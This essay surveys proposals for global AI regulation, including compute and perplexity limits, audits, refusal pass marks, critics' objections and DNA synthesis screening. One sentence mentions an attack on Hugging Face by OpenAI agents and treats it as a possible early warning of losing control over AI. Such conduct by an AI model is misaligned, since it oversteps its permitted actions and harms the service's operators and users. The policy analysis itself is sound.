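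Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence before training. Computing power also becomes a worse guide as training grows more efficient. In a later conference version of the paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10^24 operations could produce a model that would once have taken 27 times as many. Miotti would let states revise the thresholds at a yearly conference. The MIRI draft would also ban or control research into more efficient training, although Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

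The two drafts differ even more on penalties. Miotti's treaty leaves disputes to negotiation, and its signatories would promise only to negotiate in good faith about an agency to enforce it. Under the MIRI draft, a state would have five days to respond to an inquiry, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The council could then demand that the state give up chips. It could also call for sanctions or recommend stronger measures, including targeted military action if everything else had failed. Since the council can act only by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Other members could still act on their own if they had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence.

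Chesterman and Hall object to giving the two powers this position. They consider both powers indispensable in the long run, but do not want either to hold the process "hostage at the outset". They would start with a coalition of other countries, such as Britain, India and Singapore. This would probably be quicker, but most frontier developers would be outside the coalition.

### A limit on capability

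Altman and Brockman propose to measure capability with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they call it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". A tester gives the model a passage and records the probability the model assigned to each word before seeing that word. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities, so a mean of one in eight gives a score of 8, and a mean of one in four gives a better score of 4.

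OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that each company promise not to pass an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Altman and Brockman have not said where the first limit should be.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures and published Anthropic's scores. But his paper *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Companies measure it after the first stage of training, before they teach the model to write code or behave like an assistant. A limit based on perplexity would give them a reason to shift effort to the later stages, where it would not measure the gains.

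For the same reason, perplexity doesn't measure refusals, which the developer also teaches later. Two models with the same perplexity could respond quite differently to the vaccine researcher's question about a virus.

### Which designs would touch answers

The Global Call comes closest to restricting what models may answer. One of its examples is a ban on deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". Governments could read this, like Amodei's proposed ban on AI-built biological weapons, as either requiring models to refuse such help or banning the release of any model capable of giving it.

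Trager and colleagues propose that national regulators control access to models already in use and require security measures against forbidden forms of retraining and querying. In context, these measures seem aimed more at attempts to copy or alter a model than at dangerous questions. However, a regulator with that power could easily make refusing such questions a condition of a model's licence. Data centres would also have to report when customers used frontier models for high-risk purposes, and these reports could reveal some dangerous requests that a model had answered.

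Under Miotti's treaty, a country could require developers to include refusals among their safeguards. Each country would also prepare an emergency plan to halt the spread of a dangerous model, for example by cutting off online access to it. Cutting off access would stop all of the model's answers, including harmless ones.

An agency like the IAEA, or the one Chesterman and Hall want, would affect what a chatbot answers only if its safety tests checked what the model refuses and failing them had consequences.

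The MIRI draft has the harshest penalties but would do little to restrict existing chatbots' answers. Scher and colleagues deliberately preserve access to current AI, and note that controls on running models would have to be more invasive than controls on training them. They accept that nobody can stop people from using open weights already in circulation. Their cap on retraining would not prevent someone from weakening such a model's refusals, since that takes far less computing power than the cap allows. This gap is tolerable to a group that fears loss of control, but it matters a great deal to anyone who mainly fears misuse.

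### From treaty text to national law

States could restrict answers directly by agreeing on a rule such as "no model may give material help in making a biological weapon". No treaty contains this rule. If one did, diplomats would be the first to decide what it meant.

Diplomats would probably agree on the rule's subject fairly quickly. At six workshops that the Global Call's organisers convened after the launch, participants kept naming the same six areas of risk, one of which covers biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, although people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to favour them. Agreeing on the wording would be much harder. The diplomats would have to decide whether the rule binds the company that trained a model, the business that offers it in an app, or both. They would also have to decide whether "material help" means any useful help or only help beyond what a library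 provides.

If negotiators cannot agree, they may well choose a vague phrase and leave the rest to an annex. Scher and colleagues cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, since it leaves the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the IAEA. Their draft would let the head of its technical body change some limits immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. With a similar power over what chatbots may answer, an official could forbid a new kind of help within days, before any parliament had discussed it.

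Negotiators might also exempt governments from the rule. The certification scheme covers only civilian AI, so a military laboratory in a certified country could run a model without these refusals.

National legislators would next write the rule into law, choose a regulator and decide which models to cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions define general-purpose AI in some way, but only the European Union and South Korea do so by a property of the model itself, backed by a numerical trigger. The other fifteen rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. The same chatbot could therefore be covered in South Korea but not in another country. Yet nearly all these jurisdictions regulate the same four functions in similar terms, so states may find it easier to agree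 on a principle than on which models it covers.

Legislators would also choose what counts as a violation. They could punish a company for any forbidden answer, or only for failing to take reasonable precautions. Miotti's treaty is closer to the second approach for models between its two thresholds, because their developers need only show that they follow appropriate safeguards. The second approach is easier to comply with, but it makes the next step much more important. That step is the technical standard, which would define which precautions are reasonable.

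### From a standard to a pass mark

A committee of biologists, security officials and engineers would turn "material help" into categories a tester could apply. It might let models explain textbook biology to anyone, reserve some specialised help for vetted users, and forbid practical guidance on making a known weapon. The committee would have to put the virus question in one of these categories, and it is hard to know whether anyone can draw such lines well.

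Few people outside the AI companies know the models well, so the committee would depend on the companies it was helping to regulate. Trager and colleagues expect standard-setters to work closely with industry. Leading companies have already defined dangerous capabilities in their own safety policies, although the Global Call's organisers note that governments would have to strengthen those definitions and make them consistent. The committee could also draw on some outside work. In March 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began listing ways people might misuse AI in its field.

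Part of the standard would have to stay secret, since a detailed account of forbidden help could guide an attacker. The MIRI draft treats its own tests of new models the same way, with details secret by default and only summaries available to others. A scientist who thought the committee had set a limit wrongly might not be able to find out what the limit was.

Testers would then write the questions, and the regulator would set a pass mark. The tester could be a public institute, a private evaluator or even the developer. Trager and colleagues would let either the developer or a third party assess a proposed model's risks.

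Suppose the regulator allows at most one forbidden answer per 1,000 dangerous requests. A model that fails at that rate has a 0.999^n chance of getting through n independent questions without a mistake, which is about 74% for 300 questions and 5% for 3,000. Even a model that failed three times as often as permitted would have a 41% chance of a clean result on 300 questions. To be reasonably confident that a model meets the standard, the tester would need about 3,000 questions with no failures. The result would still apply only to requests like those in the test, and a determined attacker may ask in ways the tester did not think of.

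Experts would also have to grade the answers. An answer might mix useful facts with a serious error and a warning, and competent biologists could disagree about whether it gave material help. The regulator could tell graders to count doubtful cases as failures, which would make the standard stricter without amending the treaty.

A model could pass this test by refusing to discuss biology at all, so a sensible regulator would add harmless questions and limit how often the model may refuse them. The two pass marks would determine, in effect, how many vaccine researchers a chatbot may turn away for each attacker it stops. A technical official would probably set them, rather than the diplomat who signed the treaty or the legislator who voted for it.

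### Safeguard, audit and sanction

The company's engineers would decide how to pass the tests, including how much to rely on refusal training, filters or account checks, and how to adjust each one. If users asked a chatbot a million biology questions a day, and 20 of these came from people who want a weapon, a strict filter might stop 19 of the 20 but block 30,000 harmless questions. A looser setting might stop 16 and block 2,000 harmless questions. If both settings met the standard, the company could choose either.

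A company that operates in many countries might choose a stricter setting than its own regulator requires. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022), which concerns a convention on AI and human rights, suggests that AI systems could avoid anything that might count as a violation anywhere. That is reasonable for clear abuses, but for dual-use questions, the country with the broadest reading of "material help" could set the limit for users everywhere.

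A vaccine researcher would first encounter the treaty if a filter blocked a question about a virus. The notice would probably mention company policy, not international law. The researcher could then apply for trusted access, and the company's staff would decide whether the laboratory qualified, unless the law set its own criteria. A small university might find it harder than a large drug company to prove its good faith.

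A company could pass the test and then change its filters at any time, so the regulator's auditors would need to check the live service. If one conversation in a million contained a forbidden answer, an auditor who read 100,000 at random would have less than a 10% chance of finding one, and would have read many private messages. It would be more efficient for auditors to submit their own test questions through ordinary accounts, at times they chose and ideally without telling the company.

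Auditors might not be free to publish everything they find. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had high-level access to Anthropic to assess how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to disclose that this had happened. A law could at least entitle the regulator to see everything. The public would probably see even less of an audit of biological safeguards, because some redactions would protect people as well as trade secrets.

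If auditors found a breach, the national regulator would normally act first. *Negative Human Rights* recommends enforcing rules on private companies mainly through national or EU law, and going to the international level only when a state seems to be breaking the agreement or failing to protect people. The regulator could order the company to fix the problem, fine it or suspend its licence, depending on the powers legislators had granted. Since the pass mark allows a few failures, a single forbidden answer might not be a breach, and the regulator would have to judge how many failures would count as one. It might also hesitate to shut down a service that hospitals and businesses used every day.

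If the regulator did nothing, other governments could respond. The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose could withdraw the country's certificate, and the country's trading partners would then restrict imports. An agency modelled on the IAEA could refer the case to the Security Council, where the United States or China could veto any measure against itself. The agency that Chesterman and Hall propose could share what it knew with other governments. These measures would do little about a person who runs a downloaded model at home, because auditors would have no live service to test.

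## The case against, and what critics would do instead

Critics of a global AI regulator disagree with one another about as much as its supporters do. Some distrust most attempts to regulate new technology in advance. Others want substantial regulation, but through national law or by checking what DNA suppliers sell instead of what chatbots answer.

### The costs of precaution

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, calls proposals for a global regulatory authority "both unwise and unlikely to work" in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023).

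Thierer starts from what he calls permissionless innovation, a general freedom to develop and test new technology. Its opposite is the precautionary principle, under which developers wait until a regulator approves their products. He thinks people underestimate the harm precaution does, such as higher prices and products that never appear. Developers also learn by trial and error, and they can't learn much from a product they aren't allowed to release. He cites the writer J. Storrs Hall, who argued that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear technology, nanotechnology and advanced aviation.

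Aviation is an awkward example because Amodei uses it as his model of good regulation. Airliners have become extremely safe under close supervision, but they fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Thierer and Amodei could agree on both facts and still disagree about which matters more for AI.

Thierer also thinks people use the term "existential risk" too loosely for it to guide regulation. He would keep it for threats to humanity's continued existence, and objects when critics of technology apply it to the effects of social media. A regulator needs to know which harms it may act against, and he expects countries to disagree about that even more than experts do. When the Biden administration tried to set up a Disinformation Governance Board in 2022, people argued heatedly over how officials would define disinformation. This objection is weaker against Amodei's proposal, which names four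 risks, than against a general mandate to prevent existential risk. But someone would still have to decide which biology questions a named risk covers.

Global controls could create dangers of their own. Thierer expects future schemes to build on Bostrom's work, so he spends much of his paper attacking worldwide surveillance. Inspectors would have to watch everything scientists did to catch harmful work, and he expects some researchers would drop useful projects for fear of losing trade secrets or displeasing officials. He quotes a writer who calls global totalitarianism "its own existential risk".

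Thierer also worries about enforcement. The United States and Israel probably sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme with the Stuxnet computer virus, and he doubts that the UN could have mustered support for open action. He fears that governments will sabotage rivals' AI projects in the same way and provoke retaliation.

Most designs published since then are much narrower than the surveillance Thierer attacked. The organisation Trager and colleagues propose, for example, would not need to watch every laboratory. The MIRI draft is closer to what Thierer feared, because it includes inspectors and limits on research.

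He doubts that a global authority could work, partly because the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly developed such weapons on a massive scale. He also argues that computing power is too widely available to control, but his evidence for this is weaker. He relies on a 2016 article for the claim that people can do AI research at home on consumer hardware. That is still true of small models, but nobody trains a frontier model at home.

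Thierer accepts precaution for some uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons and pervasive policing by facial recognition. In 2025 he was arguing mainly about American law. In testimony to a House subcommittee that September, he urged Congress to "act promptly" on a national framework. In other testimony, he complained that European regulation and American state laws were both putting pressure on developers. He and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier also called for a single national standard that would override state laws, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*. So he wants a stronger central rule at home, though mainly to reduce the number of rules overall.

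### What a model cannot see

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a more technical objection in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They argue that whether a model's help is harmful often depends on facts outside the conversation, which the model doesn't have.

The critics' main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline, with only the linked page being malicious, and the model is not given that page. A model would have to refuse to write any emails to be sure of never writing a phishing email.

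Critics think most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is about synthetic biology in general, so a model that was certain never to help one would have to refuse all bioengineering questions, including those from vaccine researchers.

The essay allows some exceptions. Models should refuse to make sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Narayanan and Kapoor also think it reasonable for a developer to block all nude images, even though a model can't know whether the person shown consented, because the public loses little. That reasoning may extend to biology. If blanket refusals are worthwhile wherever the harm is great and few people have a legitimate need, they would probably be justified for some narrow questions about weapons, but not for general laboratory technique. Cullen's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), similarly argues that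 some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it.

A company could give the model more context, such as the user's search history. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to make AI risks worse in the long run, because it concentrates data and control. They think reviewing accounts afterwards is much easier. An account may contain hundreds of questions, and a patient human analyst can judge the pattern better than a model can judge one request. Their argument is therefore much stronger against relying on refusals than against checking accounts.

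### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025) that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so a government would need harsher and harsher rules to achieve the same effect.

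Critics also worry about relying on a single line of defence. If most services ran on a few licensed models, one flaw could affect them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. A society that counted on keeping a capability away from attackers would also be badly prepared if someone leaked a model's weights.

Narayanan and Kapoor would invest in resilience, which is a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. This means better defences at the places where an attacker would use a model's output, such as email systems and DNA suppliers. It also means early warning, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. Many of these measures would help even if the two are wrong about AI.

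They returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also for the Knight Institute. They estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. If they are right, restrictions mainly give defenders time, and the value of that time depends on how defenders use it.

The essay calls an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be. A treaty rule on chatbots' answers would act before any harm occurred and burden companies instead of attackers, but legislatures would have voted on it.

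In a more extreme example a few weeks later, the American government used its export powers to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most capable models. Anthropic temporarily disabled the models for all customers to comply in time. An opinion piece in Transformer, *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, argued that the order did not improve safety, although the writer had supported earlier attempts at government oversight.

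The May essay replied to the journalist Derek Thompson. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) argues that AI's risks are not those of a normal technology, partly because dangers can emerge that even the developers did not foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be "at real risk" from AI-assisted attacks, and accept that restricting access might help in the short run. They also think that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

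The critics acknowledge that resilience, their alternative, has a political weakness. A president can restrict one company with a single order, but resilience measures such as repairing every hospital's computers need legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. The critics do not think the American federal government is good at this.

Their case also depends on how seriously one takes loss of control. They consider a loss-of-control catastrophe the most speculative of the risks they discuss, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. But they admit that some of their recommendations, including open model releases, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Someone who sees the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face as an early warning will probably find that risk too great.

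### Who gains from strict rules

Another objection is regulatory capture, in which companies bend their regulator's rules to their own advantage. Safety rules can favor large companies even if nobody intends it, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for companies of any size. If tests and lawyers cost $2 million a year, a start-up with $10 million in revenue spends 20% of it on them, while a company with $10 billion spends 0.02%.

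Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, warns that high compliance costs and "nebulous" safety standards favour established companies. This could worsen the concentration of power that Amodei himself counts among AI's dangers. Lawmakers can exempt smaller firms. For example, two state laws on frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, have a revenue threshold of $500 million. According to Frazier, start-ups dispute that the threshold spares them. Exempting small firms from a rule on dangerous answers would be harder, because a small firm's capable model could help an attacker as much as a large firm's.

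A second version of the objection comes from people who do not want lighter rules. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that legislatures and civil society have yet to agree on how much risk from AI is tolerable, and that AI technologists have meanwhile set the thresholds themselves, using talk of an arms race and of "speculative" existential risks. This criticism applies directly to the committee that would turn a treaty's "material help" into a technical standard, because the committee would need the companies' expertise.

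Regulatory capture is hard to judge from who supports a rule, because companies might ask for regulation either because they feared a catastrophe or because they wanted to shut out competitors. The rule's details would be better evidence, for example if only three or four companies could afford to meet a standard that their own staff had drafted.

The Stimson Center, an American think tank, warns in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that export controls and limited releases may concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies. Money and political attention may also go to keeping models from bad actors instead of fixing the weak systems those actors would attack.

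### National and allied rules

Many people who accept binding rules would rather have national governments make them. In *America should not imprison frontier AI*, The Economist proposes that elected leaders decide how much risk to tolerate, then let industry bodies evaluate models under government oversight, as in American finance and electric power. It says America would ideally regulate with its allies, but doubts that Donald Trump would give up control over frontier models.

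Two existing American laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, require developers to disclose what their frontier models can do, but neither lets a regulator halt a release, according to Just Security. According to an article in Lawfare, some form of government review will probably be necessary, but a strict licensing regime could stifle innovation and make it harder for American companies to compete with China.

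A national regulator can start sooner than a global one, and it already has courts and police to enforce its decisions. Amodei's coalition of democracies would extend the same approach to allies. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, replies that a biological weapon made with a model's help would threaten members and non-members alike. He argues that a coalition would have trouble seeing what happens in the countries it excludes, and that those countries would have little reason to respect rules they didn't help write. He wants a body with broader legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

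Regulating AI globally is also in tension with racing against China. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argues that global control requires countries to slow down together while the race requires each to go as fast as it can, and that many of the most influential people in AI policy want to believe in both. Amodei's plan is open to this criticism because he would deny advanced chips to adversaries and later ask them to accept common limits.

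### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some critics and advocates already agree on one measure for companies that make DNA to order. A researcher sends the company a genetic sequence as text, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. This is useful for developing vaccines, but scientists have known for more than 20 years that they can also reconstruct viruses from synthetic DNA, as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* notes.

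Screening interrupts an attack when the attacker moves from planning to ordering physical material. Before filling an order, the company compares the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If something looks wrong, staff can ask what the order is for or refuse it. Records of past orders could also help investigators trace the material after an attack.

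Many suppliers already screen orders voluntarily, and HLTH (2026) reports that the industry has relied on safeguards from groups such as the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. But voluntary screening has the same weakness as voluntary refusals by chatbots, because an attacker can look for a supplier that does not screen.

In June 2026 an open letter asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory for DNA synthesis. The Foundation for American Innovation, one of the organisers, says in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) that supporters include American manufacturers of synthetic DNA, which would have to obey the law. Altman, Amodei and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed, according to Quartz (2026). Kapoor also signed, according to the Berkman Klein Center's notice of the letter (2026), although he and Amodei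 disagree about restricting models.

In a letter to the White House science office, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, quoted the signatories, who see "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode". Screening DNA orders still works if that happens, whether an attacker learned the biology from a chatbot, an open-weight model or a library. The supplier also has more information than a chatbot, including the exact sequence and the delivery address. Few people ever order DNA, so the checks inconvenience far fewer people than a strict filter on biology questions would.

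Screening would not, however, stop someone who already had a dangerous pathogen or owned a synthesis machine without such checks. Ossoff's letter cites studies in which AI designed new protein sequences that imitate dangerous ones, so screening methods will have to keep up with AI design tools. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends building on performance benchmarks from the American standards agency NIST and warns that regulatory capture is a risk here too.

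American policy now requires DNA screening only for federally funded science, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Congress could extend the requirement to everyone else. Hopkins expects that an American requirement could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that wanted American customers would have to comply. Trade might therefore achieve some of what supporters of a global regulator want, at least for DNA. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have parallel efforts under way.

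### Other points at which to stop an attack

Faster software patching would stop a cyberattack at the point of break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor want schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices to get AI-assisted searches for software flaws, and they want rewards for outsiders who find and report them. They point out that automated tools have been better than people at detecting vulnerabilities for years. Anyone could download many of these tools, but defenders could use them more effectively because they had deeper access to their own systems.

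A software flaw remains exploitable, though, until someone installs the fix. Suppose a restricted model can find a flaw in a hospital's software today, attackers will have an equally good model in four months, and the hospital needs a year to replace the software. The restriction shortens the dangerous period from twelve months to eight. Faster patching could shorten it much further, but without the restriction the danger would start immediately.

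Incident reporting mostly helps prevent later attempts at misuse, so it would come too late if the first attempt succeeded on a large scale. If a company caught a customer seeking help with a weapon, it would tell the authorities, who could investigate and warn other companies. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor and report misuse. They also note that the existing AI Incident Database draws on news reports and so reflects what journalists choose to cover.

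Liability, by contrast, would affect developers before any attacker appears, when they decide how much to spend on safeguards. If victims could sue, a careless developer would have more to lose. But a victim may struggle to prove that a model's help caused the harm, and the threat of lawsuits may also discourage useful products. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that developers should morally bear some of the costs of misuse, but wrote in 2024 that there was no legal tool to make them do so. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. If a pandemic killed a million people and courts awarded $1 million for each, the $1 trillion in damages would bankrupt almost any company, and a worse disaster would cost it nothing more.

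Thierer relies more on soft law, meaning norms and standards without legal force, which would also influence the developer's choices before release. Professional bodies could, for example, agree on how to test a model for dangerous biological abilities, and revise the test within months as models change. His example is the internet, where engineers' groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force developed technical standards through "rough consensus". But internet standards are harder to ignore than AI safety standards, because a computer that doesn't meet them may be unable to communicate with others, while a model that doesn't meet a safety standard still works.

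Thierer would combine soft law with constant communication between governments, modeled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. In 2023 more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible military use of AI. He acknowledges that the call let each country interpret it to suit its own needs.

### Whether defence can keep up

Advocates of restrictions can support most of these measures and still doubt that they are enough. Amodei worries that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology. A software company can distribute a fix worldwide in a day, but the first widely used COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome, and making and distributing enough doses took much longer.

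Waiting for proof of harm could add to the delay. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock note that experts often underestimate exponential trends. The International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that solar power's growth would level off, but the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year. If AI's usefulness to attackers grows in a similar way, a government that acts only on demonstrated harm may find its defences already out of date. But Winter and Bullock also warn that strict precaution may drive development to places with less oversight.

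Since 2024, some of the evidence has shifted in the advocates' favour. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that year that information was not the main obstacle for a bioterrorist, because the hard parts were tasks like obtaining materials and growing cells in a laboratory. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, writes that AI now outperforms many PhD-level virologists on questions about highly technical laboratory skills. Answering such questions is different from doing the work, but a novice could now get advice on one of the tasks the 2024 essay counted as hard. That makes both refusals and screening more valuable.

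Refusals and DNA screening also work well together. If refusals stopped 70% of would-be attackers and screening stopped 70% of the rest, 9% would get past both, compared with 30% with only one safeguard. The real share getting past both would probably be higher, since people skilled enough to get past one safeguard are more likely to get past the other. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) takes this layered approach in its plan for the United States. The plan covers both general-purpose AI models and DNA screening under prevention, and adds detection, attribution of attacks, response and resilience.

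A ban on open-weight models, however, would conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's aim of strengthening defenders, because it would take useful tools away from people such as a small hospital's security staff or an independent researcher. The loss could be serious in software, where defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws and repair them. The case for openness is weaker in biology, since a model that quickly helps someone design a pathogen may be of little immediate use to a hospital treating the patients.

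## Whether dangerous questions can be defined

An answer restriction has to specify which answers it forbids, and many critics doubt that anyone can write such a rule. Suppose three people ask a chatbot what kinds of changes would let a respiratory virus escape existing vaccines: a student revising for an exam, a researcher updating a vaccine, and an attacker who claims to be doing the same. Ideally, the student would get a general explanation, the researcher would get as much detail as the work requires, and the attacker would get no more than the student.

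Drafters could draw the line by topic, by how practical the help is, by what the asker intends or by who the asker is. Each choice would treat the three people differently:

| Line | Student | Vaccine researcher | Attacker posing as a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Practical help | General explanation | General explanation, which is too little | General explanation |
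| Intent | Full answer | Full answer | Full answer, if the lie is convincing |
| Identity | General explanation | Full answer, if the laboratory passes the checks | General explanation, unless the attacker has real credentials |

Drawing the line by who is asking comes closest to the ideal, but only if the identity checks are good. Laws and company policies already use all four lines, often in combination, and give some idea of how each would work in a chatbot.

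### Topics and lists of pathogens

A topic rule is the easiest to apply because a filter can detect a subject without any information about the asker. For the same reason, the rule can't treat the three askers differently.

Governments have often used a narrow kind of topic rule, a list of named organisms. A 2014 American policy on dual-use research covered 15 dangerous pathogens, including avian influenza and Ebola, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*. If a chatbot used such a list, it would refuse the vaccine researcher's question about a listed virus but answer the attacker's question about an unlisted one. A list also can't include an organism that nobody has made yet.

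American officials have now moved away from lists. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, looks at what an experiment might produce instead of which organism it uses. It names seven dangerous outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
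- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

The government will not fund research that has a substantial risk of producing one of these outcomes if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences".

The virus question is about the second outcome on the list, but that alone doesn't make the research dangerous under the policy, because reviewers also weigh the possible medical benefits. Scientists have long argued that experiments of this kind guide vaccine development (Infection Control Today, 2026). Reviewers therefore have to estimate how likely the bad outcome is, how much damage it would do and how valuable the research is.

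The policy gives that job to people who know the project. Scientists must first judge their own proposals and attest to the result in writing. If a proposal might be dangerous, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps analyse the risks. A national review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. A chatbot would have to make a similar judgment in a few seconds, from perhaps one paragraph of text.

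Even experts with plenty of time may not agree on what the policy means. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. He had given the previous policy an A minus, partly because it was clearer and more specific than earlier guidance, as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times. His two verdicts suggest that officials gave up some clarity. A definition based on consequences can cover new dangers that a clear list would miss, but it leaves scientists guessing about what it covers.

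The policy also mostly avoids restricting information. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person the government considers a concern. It does count "an information hazard" among the possible harms. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), it also tells officials to monitor the use of AI in biology but does not ban that use. The United States therefore has an official definition of a dangerous experiment but has not tried to use it to define dangerous questions.

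### How practical the help is

Drafters could allow explanations and forbid practical help. Under this rule, a model could explain why vaccines lose their effect but could not help anyone work out why an experiment failed. The distinction has some basis in how people learn laboratory work. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the dangers of the company's models, argues that a sufficiently advanced model, unlike a website, could help someone in real time when an unfamiliar process goes wrong and could supply practical knowledge that is otherwise hard to get.

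Such a rule would suit the student, who needs only the explanation. It would do much less to separate the researcher from the attacker, because both want practical help. The researcher may well want more of it, so the rule would mainly restrict professionals.

What counts as "material" help would also change whenever someone publishes a better manual or releases a better open-weight model, because it depends on what the asker could get elsewhere. A regulator would have to keep revising the standard or else forbid models to repeat what anyone can find.

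Another difficulty is that small pieces of help add up. Anthropic's September report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to buy goods with both military and civilian uses. The manager asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, and each request looked mundane. A rule that judged each answer by how much practical detail it contained would probably have allowed them all.

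### What the asker intends

American law has defined a crime of teaching people to make weapons since 1999, and the definition depends on intent. Section 842(p) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code covers teaching people to make or use bombs, other destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, and spreading information on the subject. Either act is a crime if the person doing it intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003).

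The section covers information "pertaining to, in whole or in part" the manufacture of an explosive, which would include a good deal of ordinary chemistry. Its scope is limited almost entirely by the requirement of intent or knowledge. An engineer who teaches quarry workers to use explosives commits no crime, but would commit one by giving the same lesson to someone the engineer knew was planning a bombing.

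Congress took years to agree on a ban on teaching people to make bombs. Within hours of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone had posted instructions for a similar bomb on the internet. The Senate soon passed a ban, but negotiators from the two chambers replaced it with a request for a study, and they dropped later versions twice. Many of the doubts were about free speech. The Supreme Court had held in *Brandenburg* that government may punish people for advocating crime only if they mean to incite it and are likely to succeed imminently. The Congressional Research Service says later court decisions seemed to leave more room for laws against instructing particular people in a specific crime. An American rule without an intent requirement might therefore face a serious constitutional challenge.

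The Justice Department's study found that bomb-making manuals were readily available. That would be a problem for a rule based on practical help, since someone who teaches bomb-making might add nothing to what a bomber could already read. It matters much less for a rule based on intent, because someone who knowingly helps a bomber is to blame even if the bomber could have found the same information in a library.

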